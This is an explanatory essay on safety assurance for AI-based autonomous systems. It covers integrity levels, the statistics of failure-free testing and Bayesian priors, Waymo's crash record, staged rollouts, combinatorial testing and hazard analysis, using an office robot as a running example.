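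The American matrix has a weakness for catastrophic hazards. The index is already 1 in category 2, so removing the last independent safeguard does not change it. A team that relied on the index alone could overlook this removal, which is the most important step towards autonomy.

Engineers can also overestimate how well people can recover from a system's failure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that operators may have to act as intelligent supervisors who can diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. This is harder than doing the job by hand, and people are bad at staying alert while a machine does it well. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator who was supposed to intervene was looking at a phone. A developer who claims C1 because someone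 is in the seat therefore needs evidence about that person, such as trials of how quickly tired operators notice a silent failure.

Barker and colleagues recommend that vessels "crawl, walk, run", starting under close human control in easy waters and gaining autonomy as evidence accumulates. The plan is sensible, but the early evidence comes from a ship whose watchkeeper catches mistakes. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of the software's reliability unless the crew have logged every time they stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

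### The failure rate and the confidence in it

An integrity level combines the failure rate that people will tolerate with how confident they must be that the system meets it. The two are easy to confuse. If we are 99 per cent sure that the robot makes no more than one late stop in 10,000, the 99 per cent describes the state of the evidence, not how often the robot stops on time.

The arithmetic of combining them is instructive. Let *a* be the tolerated chance of failure each time someone relies on the function, and let *d* be the doubt, meaning the chance that the claim is false. If the claim is false, let the chance of failure be at most *b*. Then:

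overall chance of failure ≤ (1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *b*

For the robot, *a* is 0.0001 and *d* is 0.01. If the manager knows nothing about how often the robot might stop late when the claim is false, she has to set *b* at 1. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0101 (one late stop in 99), and almost all of it comes from the doubt, *d*.

Suppose the developer now promises no more than one late stop in a million, again with 99 per cent confidence. This target is a hundred times stricter, but the bound only falls from 0.0101 to 0.0100 because the manager's doubt is still 1 per cent. If other evidence had shown that even a faulty robot would stop late no more than once in 100 times, *b* would be 0.01 and the original claim would give a bound of about one in 5,000. More critical functions therefore need greater confidence as well as lower failure rates, and evidence that limits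 how wrong a claim could be is valuable even if it does not make the claim more likely to be true.

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), separates required performance from required confidence. Teams must set performance targets for an AI component and then demonstrate them to a level of confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure". The policy adds that confidence should be commensurate with the acceptable ethical, safety, security and mission risk of the function. Because mission risk is included, a reconnaissance drone's navigation may need strong evidence even though its safety rating is low. A crash in an empty desert would injure nobody directly, but it could endanger troops who depended on the drone's pictures.

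The policy contains no scale for converting risk into confidence. Throughout the system's life, the people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. A separate ethical risk rating determines who may approve a project. The organisation running the project handles the lowest risks, and the highest go to the Ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Teams base this rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A dangerous project may therefore go to a junior approver if its safeguards look adequate on paper, although whether they work may be the hardest question in the case. ISO 26262 is more cautious because it disregards safety mechanisms at the start.

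### As good as the person it replaces?

One obvious basis for choosing the tolerated rate is the existing way of doing the job. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, the Ministry of Defence allows developers to argue that the risk is no greater than before. In its example, if people used to plan a vehicle's route, the risk of failure should be no greater when AI plans it. Where the old performance targets are still acceptable, developers may aim to be "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning that overall performance is at least as good as before.

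The comparison supplies only *a*. A developer who shows that human planners make one serious error in 1,000 routes has set a target, but must still show with enough confidence that the AI meets it. The developer may also measure human performance too narrowly. Someone planning a route may notice that the map is out of date or that the order makes no sense, and a count of planning errors leaves this out. The baseline should cover the whole job as people did it, including catching other people's mistakes.

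An overall comparison can hide who bears the risk. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue against judging automated vehicles by net risk alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers on some roads kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, while automated cars covering the same distance kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 70, but twice as many pedestrians die, and pedestrians gain nothing from the cars. The cars meet an "at least equivalent" standard on total deaths even though they are more dangerous to pedestrians. Developers who use the comparison should therefore make it separately for each group at risk.

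### What changes in the evidence

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022), by the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, shows how the work grows with criticality. It lists objectives for autonomous systems that use machine learning and, for the objectives concerning individual computations, illustrates what a team might do at two levels, "Basic" and "Very High".

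One objective is for the team to define what an algorithm must do and show that it does it. At the basic level, tests confirm this. At the very high level, the team also documents its test cases formally, has an independent party run the tests, and tests the whole platform as well as the computation. Another objective is for investigators to be able to work out what happened after an accident. A basic system need only allow recording of its most recent computation, whereas a very critical one must allow recording over a useful period. The Club's example for conventional software standards moves from Level D of the aviation standard DO-178C to Level A as criticality rises.

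DO-178C drops objectives as criticality falls, from 71 at Level A to 26 at Level D. The Safety Critical Systems Club, in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), would instead keep every objective at every level and vary only the effort and the amount of evidence. This is the safer rule for a young field, since nobody yet has the experience to say which objectives a low-criticality learned system can do without. The Club says it has less confidence in its two-level tables than in the objectives, so it asks teams to record any plausible technique they did not use and explain why, and it expects a very strong explanation when criticality is high. Users still have to justify how they interpret words such as "appropriate".

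Extra effort does not always produce extra confidence. The Ministry of Defence uses the term *assurance risk* for the risk that comes from the assurance process itself. Requirements may be imprecise or hard to trace through the system, and the system may be too complex to analyse or may change as it learns. In the arithmetic above, these problems set a minimum value for *d*. If that minimum is too high for the application, the Ministry forbids teams to adopt AI. If it is tolerable, teams must still provide assurance in proportion to the harm that wrong outputs could do.

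When nobody can raise confidence in the AI, redesign may help because it can lower the AI's criticality. Barker and colleagues apply this to controllers that keep learning in open surroundings, for which no accepted method can reduce the risk enough. They suggest stopping the learning in service, having a simpler system check critical decisions, or providing a fallback that brings the vessel to a safe state. As with the computer at Sizewell B, a second system then shares the risk. The simpler system takes on some of the criticality, so it needs evidence suited to that level.

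### Do the levels measure the right thing?

A sceptic can object that integrity levels grade a system's development process and don't measure how often the system fails. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly explain that engineers usually specify the integrity of a whole system as a failure rate, but testing and experience in service can demonstrate software failure rates only down to a limit. Many standards therefore rely on the quality of the development process, and Habli, Hawkins and Kelly see a large inductive gap between a good process and a low failure rate. For example, no calculation shows that reviewing code more carefully reduces the failure rate from one in a million hours to one in 100 million.

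Software can follow its specification and still be dangerous, as happened on a Boeing 777 flight from Perth to Kuala Lumpur in August 2005. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed four years earlier. The software correctly ignored it and used a backup, but after a restart it no longer treated the first one as faulty. When the backup also failed, the software started using the broken accelerometer again, which gave the crew false warnings and made the autopilot behave dangerously. Better checking against the specification would not have helped, because the weakness was in the design. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned safely to Perth, but an aircraft without a pilot could not have recovered this way.

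The objection is right that nobody should quote a level as a measured failure rate. Levels still help a team decide where to look hardest for faults, but the team cannot judge from the level alone how much confidence the search justifies. In the assurance case, the team has to argue from the particular faults that each technique could have found.

Many schemes also recognise only physical harm. MISRA, a British motor industry body, confines the guidance in its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) to preventing harm to people, and the severity scale in ISO 26262 counts only injuries. If a fault published private conversations recorded by the office robot's camera, nobody would be injured, so the severity would be S0 and the function would get no safety level. IEEE 1012 is broader because its consequences include financial and social loss. The Ministry of Defence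 goes further by including psychological harm and discrimination, and asks teams to consider effects on political freedom, livelihoods and access to information.

The narrower schemes are limited for a good reason. Engineers can roughly agree on whether an injury is life-threatening, but they have no common scale for comparing a broken arm with an unfair dismissal. A single score would hide that disagreement. Rating each kind of harm separately is more honest, and the highest rating can then set the rigour of any work that serves them all. Under this approach, the robot's camera software might need only weak evidence for safety but strong evidence for privacy.

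Criticality also changes when people use a system for something new. If a hospital buys the office robot to carry blood samples, a late delivery could harm a patient, and someone on crutches cannot jump out of the robot's way. Severity rises and controllability falls, although the robot is the same. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to repeat the ethical risk assessment when a material change in a project's scope suggests a change in risk. Before anyone reuses a model, the person who owns the risk must be satisfied that they have enough information about the model's assumptions, known weaknesses and intended operating conditions. The Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners has templates for recording these details. The lawyer Tom Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that a "model card" records a model's purpose, performance and limits, but teams also need a "system card" because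 the model card does not show enough of the risks of the system around the model.

These rules work when a new use begins with a new project, but people can start using general-purpose software differently without one. The Ministry's policy excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the material they produce carries little risk, but covers large language models used in human resources applications. An officer who uses such a tool to tidy up minutes may later ask it to rank candidates for promotion. Nobody has bought, retrained or reinstalled anything, so nothing prompts a new assessment. To catch the change, someone has to monitor what people use the system for as well as how well it performs.

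## Can testing alone give enough confidence in a highly critical system?

Once engineers have graded a function, someone has to show that it meets the failure rate required for that grade. The most direct way is to run the system for a long time and count its failures. This works for the office robot, but for an airliner's flight controls it would take too long to be practical, as a short calculation shows.

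### How long a failure-free test must run

Suppose a system has the same small probability *p* of failing in every hour of use, whatever happened in the hours before. It survives one hour with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* hours with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* hours without a failure wants to exclude failure rates of *p* or higher. She can do so with confidence *C* if a system that bad would have had at most a 1 − *C* chance of surviving the test:

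e⁻ᵖⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, and therefore *n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the test needs about 3/*p* hours without a failure.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the office robot fails no more than once in 1,000 hours, the developer must run it for 3,000 hours without a failure, which takes about four months of continuous running. Ten robots could do it in a fortnight. Showing no more than one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent lengthens the test by only about half. Very low target failure rates make testing impractical, because each tenfold reduction makes the test ten times longer. Failures during the test lengthen it too. For a target rate of *p* failures per hour, at 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs about 4.7/*p* hours if she sees one failure and 6.3/*p*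 if she sees two.

The figure of one in a billion comes from civil aviation. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a rate of roughly one failure in a billion hours. They also explain that a clean test proves little by itself, because without other evidence, *n* hours without failure give only about an even chance of another *n* without failure.

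Strigini (2021) points out that none of this is new, citing a paper he and Bev Littlewood published in 1993. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) describe how regulators have responded in different ways. Western aviation authorities accept evidence of good development practice and do not ask for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical tests. It can ask for these tests because a single protection system in a nuclear plant rarely has to meet such an extreme target alone.

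### What the result means, and when it holds

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The phrase is easily misread as a 95 per cent chance that a system which passed meets the limit.

How much confidence a passed test justifies can depend heavily on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. Imagine 100 designs, of which one never fails and 99 fail on average once in 1,000 hours. After 3,000 hours of testing each, the good design has passed, but so have about five of the bad ones, so only about one in six of the designs that passed is good. If 90 of the 100 had been good to begin with, over 99 per cent of those that passed the same test would be good.

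The formula also rests on three assumptions, one of which is that the trials are *independent*. A thousand passes round the same corner on the same quiet morning are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare.

The test must be *representative*, with the same mix of conditions as later use. Driving only in summer doesn't show how a car will perform in winter, and one test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate. The count provides no evidence about situations that never came up in the test.

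Finally, the system must stay *unchanged*. Strictly, a software update resets the count to zero. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that current practice tends to keep all the old evidence or discard all of it, though how much still applies depends on its relevance.

### RAND's estimate and Waymo's record

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe as the average driver. Strigini calculates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing even a modest improvement would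 take far more driving. Zhao and colleagues cite RAND's result that if the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, demonstrating it would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected over that distance.

Ten years later one company has covered nearly the first of these distances. By the end of June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Multiplying out its published crash rates gives these approximate counts:

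| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

This is ample evidence for common injuries. With 183 crashes, the 95 per cent interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, and the human rate of 3.77 is too far above that for chance to explain the gap. The last row has only three crashes, but the upper end of its interval is still about 0.03 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.21.

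Deaths are another matter. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three over this distance, and even a record with no deaths would fall just short of RAND's 275 million miles. One death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The low count in the last row does not settle the question. If all three of those crashes had killed someone, Waymo's death rate would be close to the national average for human drivers. (The comparison is rough, because the national figure includes freeways and country roads.)

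Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

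To make its comparison with human drivers fairer, Waymo limits it to the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where it drives most, and adjusts for the estimated 32 per cent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It does not adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

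An independent study found a similar result over a shorter distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. In Austin, where the sample was small, its overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its mileage and the law does not require companies to do so.

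The record is also limited as a test because Waymo combines the miles driven by many software versions, since each version alone would have too few. The figures therefore describe the fleet's average over several years. That average is the right measure of whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but it is weaker evidence about a newly released version. Waymo does not use the figures to decide whether a release is safe enough. It has to decide that beforehand, with a safety case, because the 271 million miles of driverless taxi service could only be collected after the service was allowed to start.

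### Adding what engineers know beforehand

The confidence needed for that first mile must come from a source other than the miles themselves. *Bayesian inference* is the standard way to combine this earlier confidence with test results. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability based on what she knows before the test, and updates it as results come in. But the textbook method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. Under *conservative Bayesian inference*, she states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the rate is below this target". The calculation then uses the prior that fits her statement and gives the least favourable answer.

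Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's problem. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that a driverless car is 100 times safer than the average driver. The least favourable assumption about the other 10 per cent is that the car is only just worse than the average driver, because testing is least likely to expose such a car. Her odds that the car is at least as safe as the average driver therefore start at 9 to 1. For 95 per cent confidence she needs 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Driving n miles without a failure multiplies them by roughly eᵖⁿ, where p is the average driver's failure rate per mile, so 69 million miles are enough.

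With a prior of 10 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 9. The test must multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. With even prior odds, it takes 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure. In this example, the rule of 3/*p* is appropriate for an assessor who thinks the claim is as likely to be false as true.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, use a version that starts from the chance that a system has no critical fault at all. Call this chance *c*, and let *f* be the probability that a faulty system fails each time someone relies on it. Then:

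chance of no failure in *n* uses = *c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first does not. If *c* is 0.95, the system has at least a 95 per cent chance of never failing. Confidence in a design can therefore support a claim about a billion flights, which is more than testing could cover.

An assessor who approves many systems will still approve some faulty ones, so she also wants a test. Suppose a system with *c* = 0.95 has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and she wants to know about the next 10,000. She does not know *f*, but she can try different values:

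| Failure rate if the system is faulty | Chance that a faulty system survives the test | Remaining doubt after the test | Chance of failure in the next 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 37% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 hours | 78% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 99.9% | 5.0% | 0.05% |

The worst case is an *f* of about one failure in 4,000 hours, because a system that failed much more often would probably have failed during the test, and one that fails much less often will probably survive the next 10,000 hours. Whatever *f* is, she can therefore be about 96 per cent confident that the system will run for those hours without failure. With no prior knowledge, the figure would be about 9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby's working rule is that, with a prior above 0.9, a failure-free test gives useful confidence for up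 to ten times its length.

### Rolling out in stages

Ten times is still far too little for an airliner. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the type may make hundreds of millions in service. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the regulator at first needs confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a critical failure, their flights count as evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

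Under the tenfold rule, 1,000 test flights support another 10,000. The total of 11,000 then supports 110,000 more, and each further stage also multiplies the total by 11. After five stages the total is 161 million flights, more than the about 150 million that the Airbus A320 family had made by 2019.

Most of this confidence existed before the first passenger boarded, when the chance that the design had a critical fault was already only 5 per cent. Flying in stages limits the damage from such a fault but does not remove it. Suppose the fault causes a failure once in 4,000 flights. If each aircraft makes four flights a day, a fleet of 1,000 would average one failure a day, while a fleet of ten would average one every 100 days, which leaves time to ground them. Early passengers bear a risk that benefits later ones, so a regulator should be able to defend the prior to the early passengers in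 particular.

How long a safety record can support confidence depends on how fast the fleet grows. Bishop and colleagues (2022) calculate a *confidence horizon*, the amount of future operation for which people can have a chosen level of confidence that no accident will occur. With a prior of 0.92 and a target of 95 per cent, the horizon is five times the operation so far. For a fleet of constant size, one year without an accident therefore supports that confidence for five more years. If vehicles join at a steady rate, future miles accumulate faster, and one year without an accident supports it for only about another 17 months.

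In one example, five vehicles run for two years as a pilot on a closed site such as a mine. If ten more vehicles then arrive every month, the horizon immediately drops to ten months. If only three arrive each month during the first year of production, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. A developer can therefore choose a rate of growth that keeps the risk within an agreed limit.

Waymo also expanded in steps, from Phoenix in 2020 to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The model fits Waymo less well, because it treats past and future vehicles as the same, and driverless taxis receive frequent updates. Bishop and colleagues would apply it only between updates, unless the developer can show that the changes did not make the vehicle less safe. In the simplest version of the model, a single accident caused by the software also reduces confidence to zero, since a system that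 has failed cannot be free of faults. That is reasonable in the first months, but over a long enough distance even an acceptably safe car will have an accident.

### What justifies the prior?

The method relies less on the test and more on the confidence that the assessor starts with. Bloomfield and Rushby need that confidence to exceed 0.9, and concede that formal ways of calculating it from an assurance case may have difficulty reaching that level. They expect people to make an overall judgement instead. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) say in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that expert judgement will probably always have a part in such claims.

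In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed two ways to check the judgement against experience for aviation software. One was to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives are meant to prevent. The other was to count how many such systems had been in service without that kind of failure. They acknowledged that both methods have weaknesses. Certifiers may be wrong about their own methods, and a system can have a fault that has not yet caused a failure.

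By the testing formula, the second approach needs a history of about 60 comparable designs (3 / 0.05), none with a critical fault, for an assessor to be 95 per cent confident that no more than one design in 20 has such a fault. Each design must also have been in service long enough for a fault to have appeared. Aviation may have such a history, but driverless cars do not, so a prior of 0.95 that a driverless car has no critical fault is an engineering judgement, possibly a good one, rather than a measured frequency.

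Experts have been badly wrong before. Bishop and colleagues (2022) recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX do not refute the method, because Boeing was not following established safety requirements and official oversight was weak. This is a fair defence of the method, but an assessor cannot always tell from outside whether a company is following the rules, so her prior also has to include the chance that it isn't.

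Even a small doubt then accounts for most of the early risk, as it did for the office robot's late stops. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how slowly safe operation reduces that risk. An assessor who is 80 per cent sure of a rate of one in 100,000 must see 1,000 safe missions before she can believe in a rate of even one in 10,000.

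A *backup claim*, which limits how bad the system can be if the main claim is wrong, helps from the first day. Strigini (2025) points out that safety analyses often already contain unused material that could support one.

Assessors can also underestimate risk while trying to be careful. Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable assumption depends on the question. In the table above, one failure in 4,000 hours was the worst case for the next 10,000 hours. For the next single hour, the worst case is one in 1,000, so keeping the old value would underestimate the risk by about half. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that even a cautious reading of a log that lacks detail can produce dangerously optimistic claims. They consider a monitor that either accepts a car's planned movement or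 steps in. If its log records only "failure", assessors cannot tell a needless stop from a missed danger.

"No critical fault" is hardly a credible starting point for a vehicle on public roads. Bishop and colleagues (2022) think it plausible for a mine truck with a simple, well-checked monitor that brakes for obstacles, but traffic is too complicated for that. The assessor can instead start from confidence that the failure rate is below some small limit, but this method can never justify a lower limit than the one she starts with. If she starts with one accident in 1,000 trips, even a billion safe trips will not let her claim a lower rate. The developer has to justify a lower limit with other evidence, such as simulation or formal checks of the software.

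## When is the evidence complete?

No evidence covers everything, so an assessor can only judge completeness relative to a claim. Evidence is complete when it supports the claim for every hazard, requirement, operating condition and stage of the system's life that the claim covers, or when the developer has declared what is missing. Road miles, simulations and formal checks can each leave something out, and the assessor has to find out what. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies the same idea to datasets, defining completeness as how far the data cover the scenarios that matter to the stated safety goals.

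The claim about the office robot covered twelve months on floors two and three, during office hours. The robot's developer needs evidence about December afternoons, when the corridors are darker, and about the eleventh month, when the wheels have worn smooth, but not about floor four or midnight. Trials in June with new wheels don't cover the darker corridors or the worn wheels. The developer could run more trials, or could reduce the claim to six months and daylight, in which case the existing evidence might be complete. The manager would then have to decide whether a robot with those limits is useful to her.

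### A list needs evidence of its own

An argument that goes through hazards one by one, such as the robot's blind corners and wet floors, also needs the claim that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby add a second condition, that the claim "distributes" over the list, meaning that what is true of each item separately is also true of the whole. A robot that passes separate tests for stopping in time on wet floors and at blind corners may still slide into someone at a blind corner with a wet floor, even though both hazards were on the list.

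Evidence that a list is complete has to come from how people drew it up and checked it. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to work out a general theory of what can go wrong, separately from any one case, so that others can review and reuse it. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that people with a range of experience review the operating scenarios, and that developers check them against field records from systems already in service. A single record that fits no scenario proves that the list was incomplete, but even many records that fit are weaker evidence that it is complete, because they may all come from the same short, uneventful period.

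### Sixteen million combinations

The wet blind corner is a combination of two conditions, and the number of combinations grows very fast as conditions are added. Suppose engineers describe a car's surroundings by twelve conditions, such as light, rain and road surface, and give each condition four possible values. That gives 4¹² combinations, or about 16.8 million. A single computer that took one minute to simulate each combination would need about 32 years to simulate them all. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations. With four values each, fifteen conditions would give more than a billion combinations, and twenty would give more than a trillion.

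A thousand computers could simulate the 16.8 million cases in under twelve days, but the Department warns that methods fast enough to examine so many cases rely on simplification. The most accurate tests, which put the real system to realistic use, are slow and expensive. The Department therefore advises testers to run large batches of cheap tests first, drop the conditions in which the system obviously succeeds or fails, and save the accurate tests for the rest.

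*Pairwise testing* also reduces the number of tests, by requiring only that every pair of values from different conditions occurs together in at least one test. Twelve conditions with four values each form 66 pairs of conditions, each with 16 combinations of values, so there are 1,056 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 66 of them. For example, a drive at dusk, in rain, on gravel covers dusk with rain, dusk with gravel, rain with gravel and 63 other pairs. A good test generator can cover all 1,056 in about 30 tests.

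Those 30 tests leave out most combinations of three. There are 14,080 of these, and each test covers 220, so 30 tests cover at most 6,600. If the car misses pedestrians only at dusk, in rain, on gravel, pairwise testing will more likely than not fail to reveal it. Testers can require larger combinations, at a price:

| Conditions combined | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests that could cover them |
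|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,056 | 16 |
| 3 | 14,080 | 64 |
| 4 | 126,720 | 256 |
| 6 | 3,784,704 | 4,096 |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |

How far down the table a tester should go depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90 per cent of software failures. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports a finding by the US standards agency NIST that no failure needed a combination of more than four to six inputs. These findings are encouraging for conventional software but may not carry over to a neural network that processes camera images, because two images can agree on all twelve conditions and still differ in thousands of pixels, any of which might affect the result. Testers therefore often add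 randomly chosen cases.

The method finds faults. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that generated combinations for testing Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. In some combinations the simulated car hit crossing pedestrians, and in others it could not make a simple right turn. But coverage measures how many combinations were tested, not how the car performed, so it is still 100 per cent if the car fails a tenth of the tests in a complete pairwise set.

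This kind of coverage also differs from *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. A neural network may run almost the same code for every image, so testing it on one photograph of an empty road could cover nearly all of the code.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The table assumes that the engineers chose the right twelve conditions. If they left out roadworks, full coverage of all 16.8 million combinations would not reveal the omission. Ordinary frequencies do not help either, because they divide all the probability among the types that have already appeared, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains. An estimate that leaves room for other types goes back to the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s:

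chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total encounters

Suppose the office robot has logged 2,000 encounters, and the engineers have sorted them into types such as "person walking towards the robot" and "trolley left in the corridor". If 30 types occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 30 / 2,000, or 1.5 per cent. At 200 encounters a day, the robot would meet about three new types a day.

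If we take one encounter out of the log at random and pretend it is still to come, it will be of a new type only if no other encounter in the log is of that type. This is the case for 30 of the 2,000 encounters.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examined recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, with fewer examples of each. With a still finer division, the paper placed about 95 per cent of the activity in its wearable-sensor data in types with fewer than five examples. The finer types are useful only if the differences between them affect the system's behaviour.

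The formula also assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones will resemble past ones. A fire drill might produce fifty nearly identical encounters in ten minutes, which would increase the total without adding new types, making the estimate too low. The estimate can be imprecise even when the assumptions hold. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the estimate's mean squared error is, in the worst case, about 0.61 divided by the number of encounters. For 2,000 encounters, that is an error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

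For highly critical systems, the formula has the same problem as failure-free testing. Its smallest nonzero estimate is one divided by the number of encounters, so an estimate of one in a million needs at least a million encounters. If no type occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though a rare type may remain unseen. The formula also ignores harm, so the missing 1.5 per cent could be harmless office furniture or could include toddlers. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each type by risk, but nobody can say how dangerous an unknown type is.

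### Working out the hazards

Engineers also need to know what is missing, so they have to work through what the system does. Hawkins and colleagues divide each operating scenario into steps. At some steps the robot has to establish a fact, such as whether something is in its path, and at others it has to choose an action. For each choice, the analysts list the actual situation, the situation the robot has inferred and the actions available to it, then record the outcome of each combination.

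Suppose the robot can carry on, slow down, steer round or stop. An object is either in its path or not, and the robot either believes it is there or does not, so the full table has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 rows. If the object is there and the robot believes it is, carrying on causes a collision, slowing down causes a milder one, steering round is safe, and stopping might block the corridor. If the object is there but the robot does not believe it is, the robot cannot choose to steer round it.

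Hawkins and colleagues print an extract of nine of these rows, none of which covers the robot detecting an object that isn't there. Such rows are important too, because false detections can cause accidents. In another of their examples, a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who does not exist, and the car behind could run into it. Analysts who fill in every row will consider this case even if they wouldn't have thought of it otherwise.

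Even a full table covers only the choices, objects and actions that the analysts put in it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask analysts to include encounters unrelated to the robot's task and to have the result validated, for example by an independent reviewer or through simulation.

### At the edge of the operational design domain

A claim about the whole life of a system also has to cover what happens when it leaves its ODD. Part of this analysis can be proved complete. The system is either operating autonomously or not, and is either inside or outside its ODD, which gives four states and twelve possible transitions between them. Hawkins and colleagues go through all twelve. Two should never happen, because in them the system switches to autonomous operation outside its ODD.

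Making sure that the system detects the boundary is harder. An agricultural robot may be able to work in rain but not in snow, and rain can turn gradually to sleet and then snow. Developers can build in a margin, such as a limit of 12 kilometres an hour for a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15. They can also use an indirect sign. For example, a car's fastest wiper setting could indicate too much rain. With either method, the developer has to show that the system detects the boundary in time and does not keep switching back and forth.

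The developer also needs a plan for when the system is outside its ODD. The system might return, stop somewhere safe or hand control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

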